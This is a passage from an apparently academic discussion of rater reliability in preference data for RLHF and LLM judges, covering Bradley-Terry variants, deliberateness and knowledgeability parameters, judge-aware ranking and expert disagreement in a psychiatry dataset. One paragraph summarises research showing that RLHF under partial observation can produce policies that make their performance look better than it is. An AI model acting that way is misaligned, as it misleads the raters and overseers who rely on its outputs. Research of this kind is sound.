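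All these methods judge a rater by agreement with other raters. In the unscreened data, the correlation between a rater's estimated quality and their agreement with the final ranking was 0.72. Some correlation was to be expected because the model calculates quality from that kind of agreement, though Aczel and colleagues take the result as support for the model. The correlation doesn't show that the low-scoring raters were careless. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the reasons for disagreement in human preference datasets into ten categories and finds that most disagreements come from factors such as vague tasks and differences in response style. If most raters like long answers, a careful rater who likes short ones will look like a spammer, or even an adversary.

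### Skill that varies with the question

Using one lapse rate per rater still assumes that the rater is equally attentive and well informed on every question. But a nurse may be an excellent judge of answers about dosages and a poor judge of database queries. A single score would average the two, so it would be too low for the dosage question and too high for the database one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preferences and the annotators' error rates together, then gives each annotator one reliability score. According to the paper, this avoids unfairly penalising annotators for receiving many ambiguous comparisons. But a single score cannot show which questions an annotator can be trusted on.

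Some of the weaknesses are predictable. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators checked language model outputs for specific types of error while another group scored overall quality. The overall scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and faithfulness to the source. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model's outputs disproportionately more assertive. Annotators who cannot check whether a confident answer is true may well reward its confidence.

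The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. The adjustment can be used in both RLHF and DPO. The paper describes reward models that give too much weight to length and agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness, and it attributes much of the problem to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge what they see. Developers could instead restrict annotators to easy questions, give them an AI assistant, or rely mostly on AI feedback, but according to the paper, it is unclear how practical these remedies are or how well they scale.

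One can write such an adjustment in several ways. A simple one replaces the constant β by a value for each rater k and each pair m:

P_k(i over j) = σ(β_km(r_i − r_j)).

Suppose that every pair sets a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Half of the questions are easy to check, and on these the raters choose the correct answer 95% of the time. On the other half they cannot check the facts and mostly go by length, so they choose the correct answer only 27% of the time. The correct answer therefore wins 61% of all comparisons. A reward model that learns one gap for all these pairs fits a gap of 0.45, although the easy questions alone would give 2.94. If the developer keeps β = 1 on the easy questions and sets β = 0.2 on the hard ones, the fitted gap rises to about 2.0. With β = 0 on the hard questions, their labels have no influence and the gap is 2.94.

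*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports a change in the same direction. When annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, its preference models assigned higher value to important characteristics such as factuality than existing methods did. This result does not show whether a policy trained on such a preference model writes more accurate answers.

The example also shows a limit of adjusting β. On the hard questions the raters choose the correct answer 27% of the time, but no β of zero or above can predict less than 50%. Lowering β makes these labels count less without describing the mistake behind them. A flip probability can describe it. Xu, Ye and colleagues split labelling into two stages, in which a true intention comes first and outside factors may then flip the preference. The flip probability depends on the pair, which gives

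P(i over j) = ε_m + (1 − 2ε_m)σ(Δ).

With a gap of 2.94, a flip probability of about 76% on the hard questions reproduces the 27%. The learner could then reverse these labels, as Crowd-BT does with an adversary's labels.

A gap of 3 with a 5% chance of a flip gives the same label probabilities as a gap of −3 with a 95% chance. When each rater has a single flip probability, assuming that most raters mean well is enough to choose between such explanations. But if every pair can have any flip probability, the learner can explain any set of labels with any ranking. The probability therefore has to follow from something the developer can observe about the pair, such as its topic or the difference in length, and a wrong rule will reverse good labels.

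Raters can supply some of this information. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform on which volunteers compare online videos on criteria such as reliability. Contributors can state their confidence in each judgment on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 has the same effect as skipping the question, and the algorithm uses these answers to calculate the scores. The platform also records response times to help identify which ratings came from careful thought. Stated confidence is easy to collect and varies with the question, as skill does. But it helps only if raters know when they can't judge a question well, and a fluent wrong answer can make a rater confident in a mistaken judgment.

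### Outputs that are hard to judge

Question-dependent skill matters more as language models are used for tasks that raters cannot easily check. If hard questions made up 90% of the example instead of half, the correct answer would win only 34% of comparisons, and a standard reward model would learn to score the long wrong answer higher. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make that wrong ranking more certain.

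Nobody has the true rewards, so it is difficult to measure how common such errors are in real datasets. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared human labels with the outputs of a committee of reward models and found low or no agreement on more than 25% of the dataset. As with the automated judge in *ReFigBench*, a disagreement is not always the rater's mistake, and the reward models could share a bias.

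Giving hard questions a low β keeps bad labels from doing harm, but it gives the reward model no information about those questions. The reward model has to generalize from easy ones. That may work for a general preference for correct answers, but it will not help if the reward model cannot identify which of two difficult proofs is correct.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested how unreliable supervision affects training. They used small language models and people working under time limits to produce both the example answers and the comparisons. They conclude that repeatedly refining the labels helps more under these conditions than optimising for the raters' preferences. Because their raters lacked the ability or time for the task, the resulting errors are closer to those raters make on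 hard outputs than randomly flipped labels would be.

Raters may also see only part of what an AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who applies the Boltzmann rule to what they believe happened. They prove that under certain conditions RLHF then produces policies that make their performance look better than it is, or that go to unnecessary lengths to impress the rater. A higher β does not prevent this, because it makes the rater choose the better-looking output more consistently. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore proposes modeling the rater's beliefs and interpreting the feedback in light of them.

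## Knowledgeability: raters who are consistent but mistaken

A rater who sees everything and never hurries can still have the wrong idea of what makes an output good. A teacher who overrates elegant prose will pick the more elegant of two essays on Monday and again on Friday. The two labels agree, so the teacher seems to have a very high β, but both labels are wrong if the other essay is better. Deliberateness measures how faithfully raters follow their own opinion. A second parameter, knowledgeability λ, measures how close that opinion is to the true reward.

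Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, introduced the two parameters for demonstrations, in which an expert picks one action from a list. In their model, an expert may pick a poor action because they have imperfect knowledge of the reward or because they fail to act on that knowledge. In an earlier model by Beliaev and colleagues, the demonstrator knows the reward perfectly but sometimes acts at random, much like a rater who sometimes guesses. Hao and colleagues call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic.

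*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) extended the two parameters to pairwise preferences. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied them to comparisons of whole sequences of actions, such as multi-turn conversations.

### How the two-parameter rater chooses

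The model represents each output by a feature vector φ, a list of numbers that record its properties. For an essay, the features might be accuracy and polish. In an image-generation experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues use three features for each step, one of which measures how well the finished image matches the prompt. A second list, θ, contains the true weight of each feature. The reward of an output is the weighted sum of its features, r = ⟨φ, θ⟩. Standard reward models also have this form, where φ is the network's final internal state and θ holds the weights of the linear layer on top.

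The rater does not know θ and judges by a personal list of weights, ϑ. The model draws ϑ from a normal distribution centred on θ with covariance I/λ², where I is the identity matrix. Each of the rater's weights therefore misses the true weight by an independent error with standard deviation 1/λ. As λ goes to infinity, ϑ coincides with θ. The rater then prefers output 0 to output 1 with probability

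P(0 over 1) = σ(β⟨φ_0 − φ_1, ϑ⟩).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with deliberateness β, except that it uses the gap the rater perceives. The model draws the errors in ϑ once, so they affect every label the rater gives, whereas it draws new noise, controlled by β, for each label.

Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 3 and polish a true weight of 1. Output 0 is 0.6 higher on accuracy and 0.8 lower on polish, so the true gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 in its favor. A rater who gives both features a weight of 2 perceives a gap of 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. This rater chooses the better output 40% of the time at β = 1, 1.8% of the time at β = 10, and never at infinite β. Raising β makes the labels worse on this pair because the rater follows a mistaken opinion more consistently.

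The same rater is more likely to choose the more accurate of two equally polished outputs. At infinite β, the rater mislabels a pair only when one output is more accurate and the other is more polished, and then only for some trade-offs. If the feature differences in a dataset point in all directions equally often, the share of mislabelled pairs is the angle between θ and ϑ divided by 180 degrees. Here the angle is 26.6 degrees, so the rater mislabels about 15% of pairs.

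### Four combinations of β and λ

The table applies the model to the pair in the example, whose true gap is 1. It averages over many raters with the same β and λ, each with their own ϑ. The last column assumes that one rater labels the pair many times and the developer takes the majority answer.

| β | λ | One label is correct | Same answer when asked again | Majority of one rater's labels is correct |
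|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.7% | 64.4% | 84.1% |
| 1 | infinite | 73.1% | 60.7% | 100% |
| infinite | 1 | 84.1% | 100% | 84.1% |
| infinite | infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When β = 1 and λ = 1, raters label the same pair inconsistently, and many of them favor the worse output. Raters with β = 1 and perfect knowledge (infinite λ) are just as inconsistent, but they favor the better output, so repeating the comparison removes all of their errors. Raters with infinite β and λ = 1 are more likely to be right on a single label than raters with β = 1 and perfect knowledge, but each of them always gives the same label for this pair, whether right or wrong. When both parameters are infinite, raters always pick the better output.

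Self-agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Among raters with β = 1, the less knowledgeable ones repeat their answers slightly more often, because errors in their weights can make a pair seem more clear-cut than it is. A rater with infinite β and λ close to zero never changes an answer but is right only about half the time, because their weights are practically arbitrary.

To test algorithms that expect noisy labels, both papers on preferences simulate a rater who is deterministic but fallible. Agnihotri and colleagues use λ = 10 and λ = 1,000.

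### The chance of a persistent error

The 84.1% in the table comes from a formula that holds for any pair. Let Δ be the true gap, where output 0 is the better one, and let ‖φ_0 − φ_1‖ be the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors.

1. Write the rater's weights as ϑ = θ + z/λ, where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers.
2. The perceived gap is then ⟨φ_0 − φ_1, ϑ⟩ = Δ + ⟨φ_0 − φ_1, z⟩/λ.
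3. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. The perceived gap is therefore normal with mean Δ and standard deviation ‖φ_0 − φ_1‖/λ.
4. A rater with infinite β picks the wrong output when the perceived gap is negative. The probability of this is Φ(−λΔ/‖φ_0 − φ_1‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

When the gap and the distance are both 1, the probability is 15.9% at λ = 1, 2.3% at λ = 2 and 0.13% at λ = 3. At finite β, the formula gives the share of raters who choose the worse output in more than half of their labels.

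Unlike errors due to a low β, these errors depend on the distance in the denominator as well as the true gap. Suppose two outputs still have a true gap of 1 but differ much more in their features, so that the distance is 3. At λ = 1, the chance of a persistent error rises from 15.9% to 37%, because large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel and a small error in the weights can reverse the rater's preference. Doubling every feature difference doubles both the gap and the distance, so the chance of a persistent error stays the same. Under σ(βΔ) with correct weights, doubling the gap always makes the label more reliable.

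A value of λ also means little unless we know the scale of the features. If a developer records accuracy and polish on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the weights become ten times smaller and the same rater's λ becomes ten times larger.

Agnihotri and colleagues derive a bound on the rater's probability of error, but they count a label as an error when it contradicts the rater's own scores. By that definition, a rater with infinite β never errs, even one who ranks the example pair in the wrong order. Their printed bound also gets smaller as λ falls, which would make less knowledgeable raters more reliable. The proof's last step seems to contain a sign error, since the line before it implies the opposite.

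The model gives every weight the same expected error, so it cannot represent a rater whose skill varies with the question. A separate λ for each feature would allow for that. The model also assumes that the rater judges each feature correctly and errs only in weighing them. A rater who believes a false claim misjudges the output's accuracy and would mislabel the pair even with perfect weights.

### Asking again and asking someone else

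If a deterministic rater labels the same pair a thousand times, the developer learns nothing from the last 999 labels. If the rater wavers, repeated labels show which response the rater tends to prefer, but they don't correct a mistaken preference. In the table, the majority of one rater's labels is correct 84.1% of the time at λ = 1, for any positive β.

Asking a second rater gives a new draw of ϑ. If raters err independently and each is right about the example pair with probability 84.1%, a majority vote of three is right 93% of the time, a vote of five 97% and a vote of eleven 99.6%. The developer would make fewer errors if raters could report the size of the gap they perceive. Averaging the weights of n raters divides the variance of the errors by n, so the average is as accurate as one rater with knowledgeability λ√n. With nine raters at λ = 1, the average would be wrong about the example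 pair 0.13% of the time, the same as one rater with λ = 3. A majority vote of the nine would be wrong more often, 0.7% of the time, because votes don't record how wide each rater thinks the gap is.

The best use of a labelling budget therefore depends on which kind of error is more common. A second label from the same rater is as useful as one from a new rater if raters are well informed but inconsistent, and less useful if they are consistent but sometimes mistaken.

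### Stable disagreement that looks like noise

Now suppose a developer has a large pool of raters with infinite β and the same finite λ, and sends a pair to many of them, one label each. The share who choose the better output is

Φ(λΔ/‖φ_0 − φ_1‖).

This is a normal curve like the one in Thurstone's model, with a spread that depends on the pair. Yet each rater in the pool always gives the same answer for a given pair, as do the annotators from whom Sun and colleagues derived the logistic curve. The shape of the curve in pooled data depends on how opinions vary across raters.

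A Bradley-Terry model with a single β for all raters treats the disagreement as noise. On the example pair, 84.1% of the pool choose the better output, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 1.67. Since the true gap is 1, the developer would infer that raters have a β of 1.67, although each rater's β is infinite. If the distance between the feature vectors is 3, the true gap is still 1, but only 63% choose the better output and the fitted gap is 0.53. The second pair would then appear closer in quality because raters disagree more about it.

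The confusion also affects how certain the developer should be. Suppose ten deterministic raters with λ = 1 each label 1,000 pairs that all involve the same trade-off between accuracy and polish. Each rater gives the same answer a thousand times, so the 10,000 labels contain only ten independent opinions. The standard error of the share who favor the more accurate output is about 12 percentage points. If the developer treats the labels as independent, as the Bradley-Terry likelihood does, the calculated standard error is only 0.4 points.

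### Errors that raters share

A larger pool helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose a fraction ρ of the variance in each weight's error is common to all raters, and the rest is individual. Averaging over an unlimited number of raters removes the individual part and leaves the common part, with variance ρ/λ². The chance that the majority of an unlimited pool has a pair the wrong way round is

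Φ(−λΔ/(√ρ · ‖φ_0 − φ_1‖)).

For the example pair at λ = 1, the average of an unlimited pool of raters ranks the pair wrongly with probability 2.3% when a quarter of the error variance is common to all raters, and 7.9% when half of it is. If the errors are entirely common, the probability is 15.9%, the same as for a single rater. When half of the variance is common, the average of an unlimited pool is no better than the average of two independent raters.

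Shared errors also make a pool look more competent. Two deterministic raters with independent errors and λ = 1 agree on the example pair 73% of the time. If they share all their errors, they always agree, although each is still right only 84.1% of the time. Methods that score raters by their agreement with other raters, such as Crowd-BT, would then give high scores to everyone who shares the mistake.

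Raters probably share some errors, because they often follow the same written guidelines, and professionals may have learned from the same textbooks. Copies of one LLM judge presumably have almost the same ϑ, so polling ten of them is closer to asking one rater ten times. If annotators as a group give too little weight to factual accuracy, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found, their weights are not centred on θ. Agnihotri and colleagues describe how to extend their 2024 algorithm to several experts with different β and λ. The extension penalises each expert separately for departing from θ, which amounts to assuming that their errors are independent.

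### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Experts can disagree even when they are well trained and have time to think. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, collected such disagreements for MENTAT, a dataset that tests language models on everyday decisions in mental healthcare. Practising psychiatrists in the United States wrote and checked its 203 questions, each with five possible answers, without help from a language model. They made sure that questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring had only one correct answer, but deliberately gave the other 57, on triage and documentation, several plausible answers. In one of these, the test-taker must choose the most appropriate response when a psychiatrist notices a patient across the room at the gym and the patient smiles and waves.

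Eight experts used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how valid they considered each of the five answer options for these 57 questions. The interface varied the order of the options and the starting position of the sliders, so that a habit of favoring the top option would not look like a shared opinion. The experts completed 657 annotations, or about 11.5 per question.

Lamparth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the questions, α ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8, so on some questions the experts agreed no better than chance. These values don't show how often psychiatrists disagree in general, because the questions were meant to divide them and the researchers kept every question regardless of its α.

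A low α can result from stable differences of opinion or from experts who waver. Repeated ratings by the same person could separate the two. Eight experts completed 657 annotations on 57 questions, an average of 82 per expert, so some of them must have rated the same question more than once.

The researchers turned the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-rated of two options as the winner. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which all experts share one set of scores for the answers, and each expert has an offset and a slope (a β_k between 0.5 and 2). The model can represent an expert who separates the options more or less sharply than colleagues, but it has no counterpart to a personal ϑ. If one psychiatrist consistently favors hospital admission where the others favor outpatient care, the model can only represent those choices as unlikely outcomes. The researchers themselves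 assume that most differences between the experts are legitimate, since some clinicians apply stricter criteria than others.

The fitted scores give each answer a probability of being preferred. The answer that the question's author considered best always ranked among the top three of the five. Under a basic Bradley-Terry model without the slopes and offsets, it ranked last on at least one question. Lamparth and colleagues caution that agreement with the author's choice is not an ideal measure. An author's answer to an ambiguous question is also just another expert opinion.

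Most of the 57 questions, however, include one or two answers that are plainly wrong because they break clinical procedure or contain a factual mistake, such as an incorrect billing code. One expert identified these answers, and the researchers set their probability to zero after fitting the model. In most cases the probability fitted to the pooled ratings was already below 20%, the chance level for five options, but in the rest it was 20% or higher. Expert disagreement in MENTAT therefore seems to include both legitimate differences and mistakes, and the fitted probabilities do not distinguish them.

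### When disagreement is not error

Agnihotri and colleagues offer a second interpretation of λ, which they repeat in their 2026 paper. Suppose a developer trains a model on preferences from the general population and then adapts it to one user. Then θ contains the user's weights, ϑ contains the population's, and λ measures how closely the two match. The mathematics is the same, but neither the user nor the population is mistaken. The formula Φ(−λΔ/‖φ_0 − φ_1‖) gives the chance that they put a pair in opposite orders.

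The remedy depends on the interpretation. If raters are estimating a fact, it makes sense to look for more knowledgeable raters or to let a majority decide. If they are expressing tastes, a majority vote finds the most common taste and overrides the others. Suppose individual users differ from the population with λ = 1 and the population slightly prefers detailed answers to brief ones, with both the gap and the distance equal to 1. A model trained on the majority's choice will give detailed answers to everyone, including the 15.9% of users who would rather have a brief one. More labels from the population will not help those users, so the developer has to collect preferences from them.

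The two interpretations can apply to the same dataset. Lamparth and colleagues limited MENTAT to the United States because rules such as those for involuntary commitment and record keeping differ materially between countries. They argue that a dataset covering several countries would mix incompatible norms and add noise to the labels. A psychiatrist from abroad might know the law at home perfectly and still have a low λ by American standards. Nobody could tell from the labels alone whether they reflect ignorance of American law or knowledge of another country's law. An incorrect billing code is easier to classify as a mistake because anyone can look up the correct one.

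## Estimating competence from the labels alone

A developer usually knows neither the rewards of the outputs nor the competence of the raters. One rater's labels aren't enough to separate the two, because they determine only the product of the rater's competence β and each reward gap Δ. But if several raters judge the same outputs, the reward gaps are the same for all of them, so any difference that persists over many labels in how consistently they choose must come from the raters.

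Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use this to rank language models. Other language models judge the answers, and no human labels are needed. In their model, judge k prefers the answer of model i to that of model j with probability

P_k(i over j) = σ(β_k(s_i − s_j)).

The score s_i serves as a reward, but for a whole model rather than a single output. Xu and colleagues write the deliberateness β_k as γ_k and call it discrimination.

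### Two raters and three outputs

The outputs A, B and C from the earlier example have rewards 0, 1 and 3. The first rater has β = 2 and the second has β = 0.5.

| Comparison | Rater 1: probability | Rater 1: log-odds | Rater 2: probability | Rater 2: log-odds | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.881 | 2 | 0.622 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C over B | 0.982 | 4 | 0.731 | 1 | 4 |
| C over A | 0.998 | 6 | 0.818 | 1.5 | 4 |

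A developer who knows these probabilities but not the rewards can divide the first rater's log-odds by the second's. The reward gap cancels, so the first rater's competence parameter must be four times the second's. The ratio should also be the same for every pair. If it shrinks as the gap widens, the first rater probably lapses occasionally.

Two raters can be compared even if they label different pairs. Suppose the first rater compares only A with B and B with C, and the second compares only A with C. The first rater's log-odds add up to 6 from A to C, and dividing by the second rater's log-odds of 1.5 again gives 4. But two raters who have no outputs in common can't be compared unless other raters link them.

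Real data consist of labels rather than probabilities, so the ratio is uncertain. If each rater labels the pair A and B 100 times, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 9.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the weaker rater, whose log-odds of 0.5 have a standard error of 0.2.

### What the labels determine

Xu and colleagues prove exactly how much can be inferred from the labels. Suppose two sets of values, (s, β) and (s′, β′), give the same probability for every judge and every pair.

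1. Since σ is strictly increasing, β_k(s_i − s_j) = β′_k(s′_i − s′_j) for every judge k.
2. For judge k, each new gap is therefore the old gap multiplied by β_k/β′_k.
3. All judges share the same scores. If at least one old gap is not zero, the factor β_k/β′_k must be the same for every judge. Call it a.
4. It follows that s′_i = a·s_i + b for some constant b, and β′_k = β_k/a.

The labels thus determine the scores up to a shift b and a factor a, and the β_k up to a factor 1/a. The proof requires at least two models of different quality. If all models were equally good, every judge would choose at random, so the labels would contain no information about β_k.

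To obtain a single answer, Xu and colleagues require the scores and the logarithms of the β_k each to sum to zero, which makes the geometric mean of the β_k equal to 1. In the two-rater example, the scores become −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, and the β_k become 2 and 0.5. Raters with β = 20 and β = 5 would get the same estimates if the gaps between scores were a tenth as wide. An estimate of 2 therefore means twice the geometric mean of this pool, which is set to 1 whether the judges are excellent or poor.

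One of their fits shows how much a judge's estimate depends on the other judges in the pool. Among eight judges, the estimates ranged from 0.046, for a judge whose choices were nearly random, to 3.51. If the developer removed the nearly random judge and the other scores kept their proportions, the normalisation would divide the remaining seven estimates by 1.55. The best judge's estimate would drop from 3.51 to 2.26 with no change in that judge's choices.

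The factor a can also be negative, which creates the same ambiguity as in Crowd-BT. With a = −1, the ranking in the example reverses and the raters' β values become −2 and −0.5, but every probability stays the same. Xu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by allowing only positive β_k, which assumes that no judge systematically prefers the worse answer. If a judge does, the fitted β_k is close to zero, so that judge's labels have almost no effect on the fit, whereas a negative β_k would have reversed them and made them useful.

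### Joint maximum likelihood

The first method is to search for the scores and the β_k that together make the labels most probable. Xu and colleagues do this in small steps.

1. For each label, calculate the predicted probability σ(β_k(s_i − s_j)) from the current values.
2. Subtract it from 1 if the judge chose model i, from 0 if the judge chose j, and from 0.5 if the judge called a tie. The result is the surprise.
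3. Raise s_i and lower s_j in proportion to β_k times the surprise.
4. Change log β_k in proportion to the surprise times β_k(s_i − s_j). This raises β_k when the judge chose the model with the higher score and lowers it otherwise.
5. Subtract the average from the scores and from the log β_k, and repeat until the values stop changing.

Estimating log β_k instead of β_k keeps β_k positive. Suppose both raters from the example choose A over B when B's current score is 1 higher than A's. The first rater's label pushes the scores with a strength of 2 × 0.881 = 1.76, and the second rater's with a strength of 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.31. The first rater's label therefore affects the scores more than five times as much, but it also lowers that rater's β_k more.

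Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as labels accumulate, and that their errors become normally distributed, so a developer can compute confidence intervals for them. They tested the intervals on simulated data with 10 to 100 models and 5 to 20 judges, generating 500 datasets for each setting. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. The intervals from a standard Bradley-Terry model, with β_k = 1 for every judge, contained it less often, and their coverage fell as the number of labels grew.

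The reason is that a mixture of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. If the two raters in the example label every pair equally often, B beats A in 75.2% of comparisons, C beats B in 85.7% and C beats A in 90.8%. These rates correspond to gaps of 1.11, 1.79 and 2.28, but the true gaps are 1, 2 and 3. More labels narrow the intervals but do not remove the distortion.

This failure does not always make the ranking wrong. When every judge sees every pair equally often, as was nearly the case in the simulation, the better model still wins most of its comparisons, and the standard Bradley-Terry model will find the right order given enough labels. Some of the intervals may miss the true scores only because the fit stretches all scores by the same factor, which leaves the ranking correct. Ignoring β_k is riskier when some models face mostly careful judges and others mostly careless ones.

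### Rankings of real language models

To test the method on real answers, Xu and colleagues collected 36,000 comparisons among 45 language models. The 18 judges were also language models, many of them among the 45 being ranked. The researchers formed a pool of six weaker judges and two stronger ones. The ranking from the standard Bradley-Terry model had a Spearman correlation of 0.832 with the reference ranking, where 1 means an identical order. Estimating β_k raised the correlation to 0.921.

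However, the reference was the ranking that the researchers' own method produced from the full dataset. The result shows that the method can recover most of its whole-panel ranking from a poor pool of judges. It does not show that either ranking is right, and a reference made with the same weighting favors the weighted method. The two judges they had picked as strong got the highest β_k, 3.51 and 2.91, but one of the six supposedly weaker judges, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, was close behind at 2.84.

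Ten LLM judges compared the answers of 20 models from Chatbot Arena, and Xu and colleagues checked the result against an independent Bradley-Terry ranking based on human votes. Including β_k raised the correlation from 0.970 to 0.996. The sum of squared rank differences between the two lists fell from 40 to 6, and three separate swaps of neighboring models would be enough to produce a sum of 6.

Some of these changes in rank reflect very small differences in score. GPT-4 moved from third place to first with a score of 0.728, but Claude-v1 came second with 0.725 and an almost identical confidence interval. Xu and colleagues also report that the average interval was 5.4% narrower with β_k, which they take as a gain in precision. But the scores also spanned a smaller range, from −0.58 to 0.73 instead of −0.82 to 1.11. Relative to that range, the intervals were wider with β_k (20% of the range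 against 14%).

A judge's size was a poor guide to its estimated β_k. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, β_k was 1.80 for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters and 1.13 for a DeepSeek judge with 671 billion. Most judges had similar values on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, but one went from 0.09 to 0.80. Xu and colleagues also let β_k vary with the length of the question. Some judges became more decisive on long questions and others less, but no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

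Each additional judge adds another parameter, β_k, to estimate and, with a fixed budget, leaves fewer labels for the other judges. Larger panels sometimes produced less accurate rankings when labels were scarce, but they did better when labels were plentiful.

### Soft labels from a jury of language models

Before an LLM judge answers, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a developer with access to the model can read these probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses them as soft labels in a method called BT-σ. The σ is a number that divides each judge's gaps, so it is the inverse of β_k.

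The first step is to ask each judge about every pair in both orders. If a judge gives output i a probability of 0.6 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the soft label is the average, 0.65. This removes a general preference for the first or the second position. The second step is to find the scores and the β_k that minimise the sum of

−p·log σ(β_kΔ) − (1 − p)·log(1 − σ(β_kΔ))

over all judges and pairs, where p is the soft label for i over j. With p equal to 1 or 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A standard optimiser usually needs fewer than 100 rounds.

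If all the β_k are fixed at 1, the best scores are those whose predictions match the average of the judges' probabilities. Fitting a soft Bradley-Terry model to the whole jury is then the same as fitting it to the averaged probabilities, so an erratic judge counts as much as a steady one. With separate β_k, the optimiser multiplies each judge's prediction errors by β_k before balancing them.

Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges. The SummEval dataset contains 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and Topical-Chat contains 60 conversations with six possible replies each. People had rated all these texts on four criteria, such as coherence and fluency. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four criteria.

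| Method | Labels | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | soft | 45.15 | 54.64 |
| Bradley-Terry | binary | 47.34 | 57.26 |
| Crowd-BT | binary | 48.35 | not reported |
| BT-σ | binary | 48.31 | 60.15 |
| Bradley-Terry | soft | 49.40 | 58.50 |
| BT-σ | soft | 50.50 | 59.84 |

On SummEval, estimating β_k improves the soft Bradley-Terry model by 1.1 points. Most of the gain comes from coherence, where the correlation rises from 53.94 to 57.38, while the correlation for factual consistency falls slightly. Qian and colleagues tested for statistical significance only against the plain average of probabilities, so we don't know whether the 1.1-point gain is due to chance. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the eight judges, is also a strong alternative to the full jury, reaching 50.40 by itself with a soft Bradley-Terry model. But to know in advance that it was the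 best, a developer would need human ratings, which BT-σ doesn't require.

Qian and colleagues write that the judge's factor is meaningful only when there are several judges and their labels are soft. This seems to contradict the theorem of Xu and colleagues, who identify β_k from binary labels. Qian and colleagues argue that the scores can absorb a single overall factor. That is true for one judge, whether the labels are binary or soft, and for several judges who share one factor. It doesn't apply when each of several judges has a separate factor, because changing the scores to suit one judge would spoil the fit for the others. The theorem is about probabilities, which the frequencies of binary labels approach over many comparisons.

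The results in the table support this reading. Adding β_k to the model for binary labels improves the ranking by about 1 point on SummEval and 2.9 on Topical-Chat, which it could not do if β_k had no meaning for such labels. On Topical-Chat, the binary version of BT-σ has the highest average of all the methods. Soft labels add information from each single comparison. A soft label of 0.65 shows that the judge was unsure, whereas a binary label shows this only when it conflicts with other labels. But on Topical-Chat the judges' probabilities contradicted one another so often that it helped to ignore their sizes and keep only the judges' choices.

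### A Bayesian estimate for raters with few labels

People hired online often label only a few dozen pairs each, which is little data for estimating a separate parameter for each person. To address this, the Bayesian mixture model of Aczel and colleagues puts priors on the strengths of the items and on q_k, the probability that rater k makes an informed judgment. It fixes β at 1 for all raters.

Once the algorithm has weighted each label by the probability that it was informed, two formulas give the new estimates directly, with no step size to tune. With the settings that Aczel and colleagues used, the first is

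q_k = (sum of the rater's weights + 9) / (number of the rater's labels + 10).

The prior thus acts like ten additional labels per rater, nine of them informed. The second formula updates the strength p_i of each item:

p_i = (total weight of i's wins + 4) / (Σ_j W_ij/(p_i + p_j) + 0.1).

Here W_ij is the total weight of the comparisons between i and j, and the strengths on the right are those from the previous round. The 4 and the 0.1 come from the prior on the strengths and keep the strengths from reaching zero or infinity. No round can worsen the overall fit, which includes the prior, but the procedure can still stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution.

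If the model gives the better item a 90% chance in every pair, a rater who agrees with the model on 36 of 40 pairs gets an estimated q_k of 0.93. A rater who clicks at random and agrees on 20 of 40 gets an estimate of 0.51, although the true value is zero. After 400 random clicks, the estimate falls to 0.18. The prior raises the estimates of conscientious raters who had an unlucky run, but also those of spammers who leave early.

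Aczel and colleagues find that their method beats a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without q_k only when there are several raters and many comparisons per rater. On their full image-compression dataset, in which 112 raters gave about 36 labels each, their method picked the winner of the official leaderboard in 99% of resampled datasets, compared with 75% for the model without q_k.

The second figure depends heavily on the prior for the strengths. When Aczel and colleagues used a much stronger prior, which pulls the strengths closer together, the model without q_k also picked the winner more than 99% of the time. Its agreement with the whole ranking fell from a Kendall's tau of 0.924 to 0.904. On a smaller dataset with 40 raters, the same change helped the model without q_k less, and the mixture stayed ahead by 77% to 72%. Estimating competence seems to help when raters are uneven, but a better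 choice of prior could also explain some of the advantage on the larger dataset.

### A rater who never contradicts the ranking

Maximum likelihood has trouble with very good raters. Suppose the other raters have already fixed the scores, and rater k labels 100 pairs with a gap of 1. If 99 of the labels favor the output with the higher score, the best estimate is β_k = log(99), or about 4.6. With 999 out of 1,000 it is 6.9. If all the labels favor the higher score, their log-likelihood is

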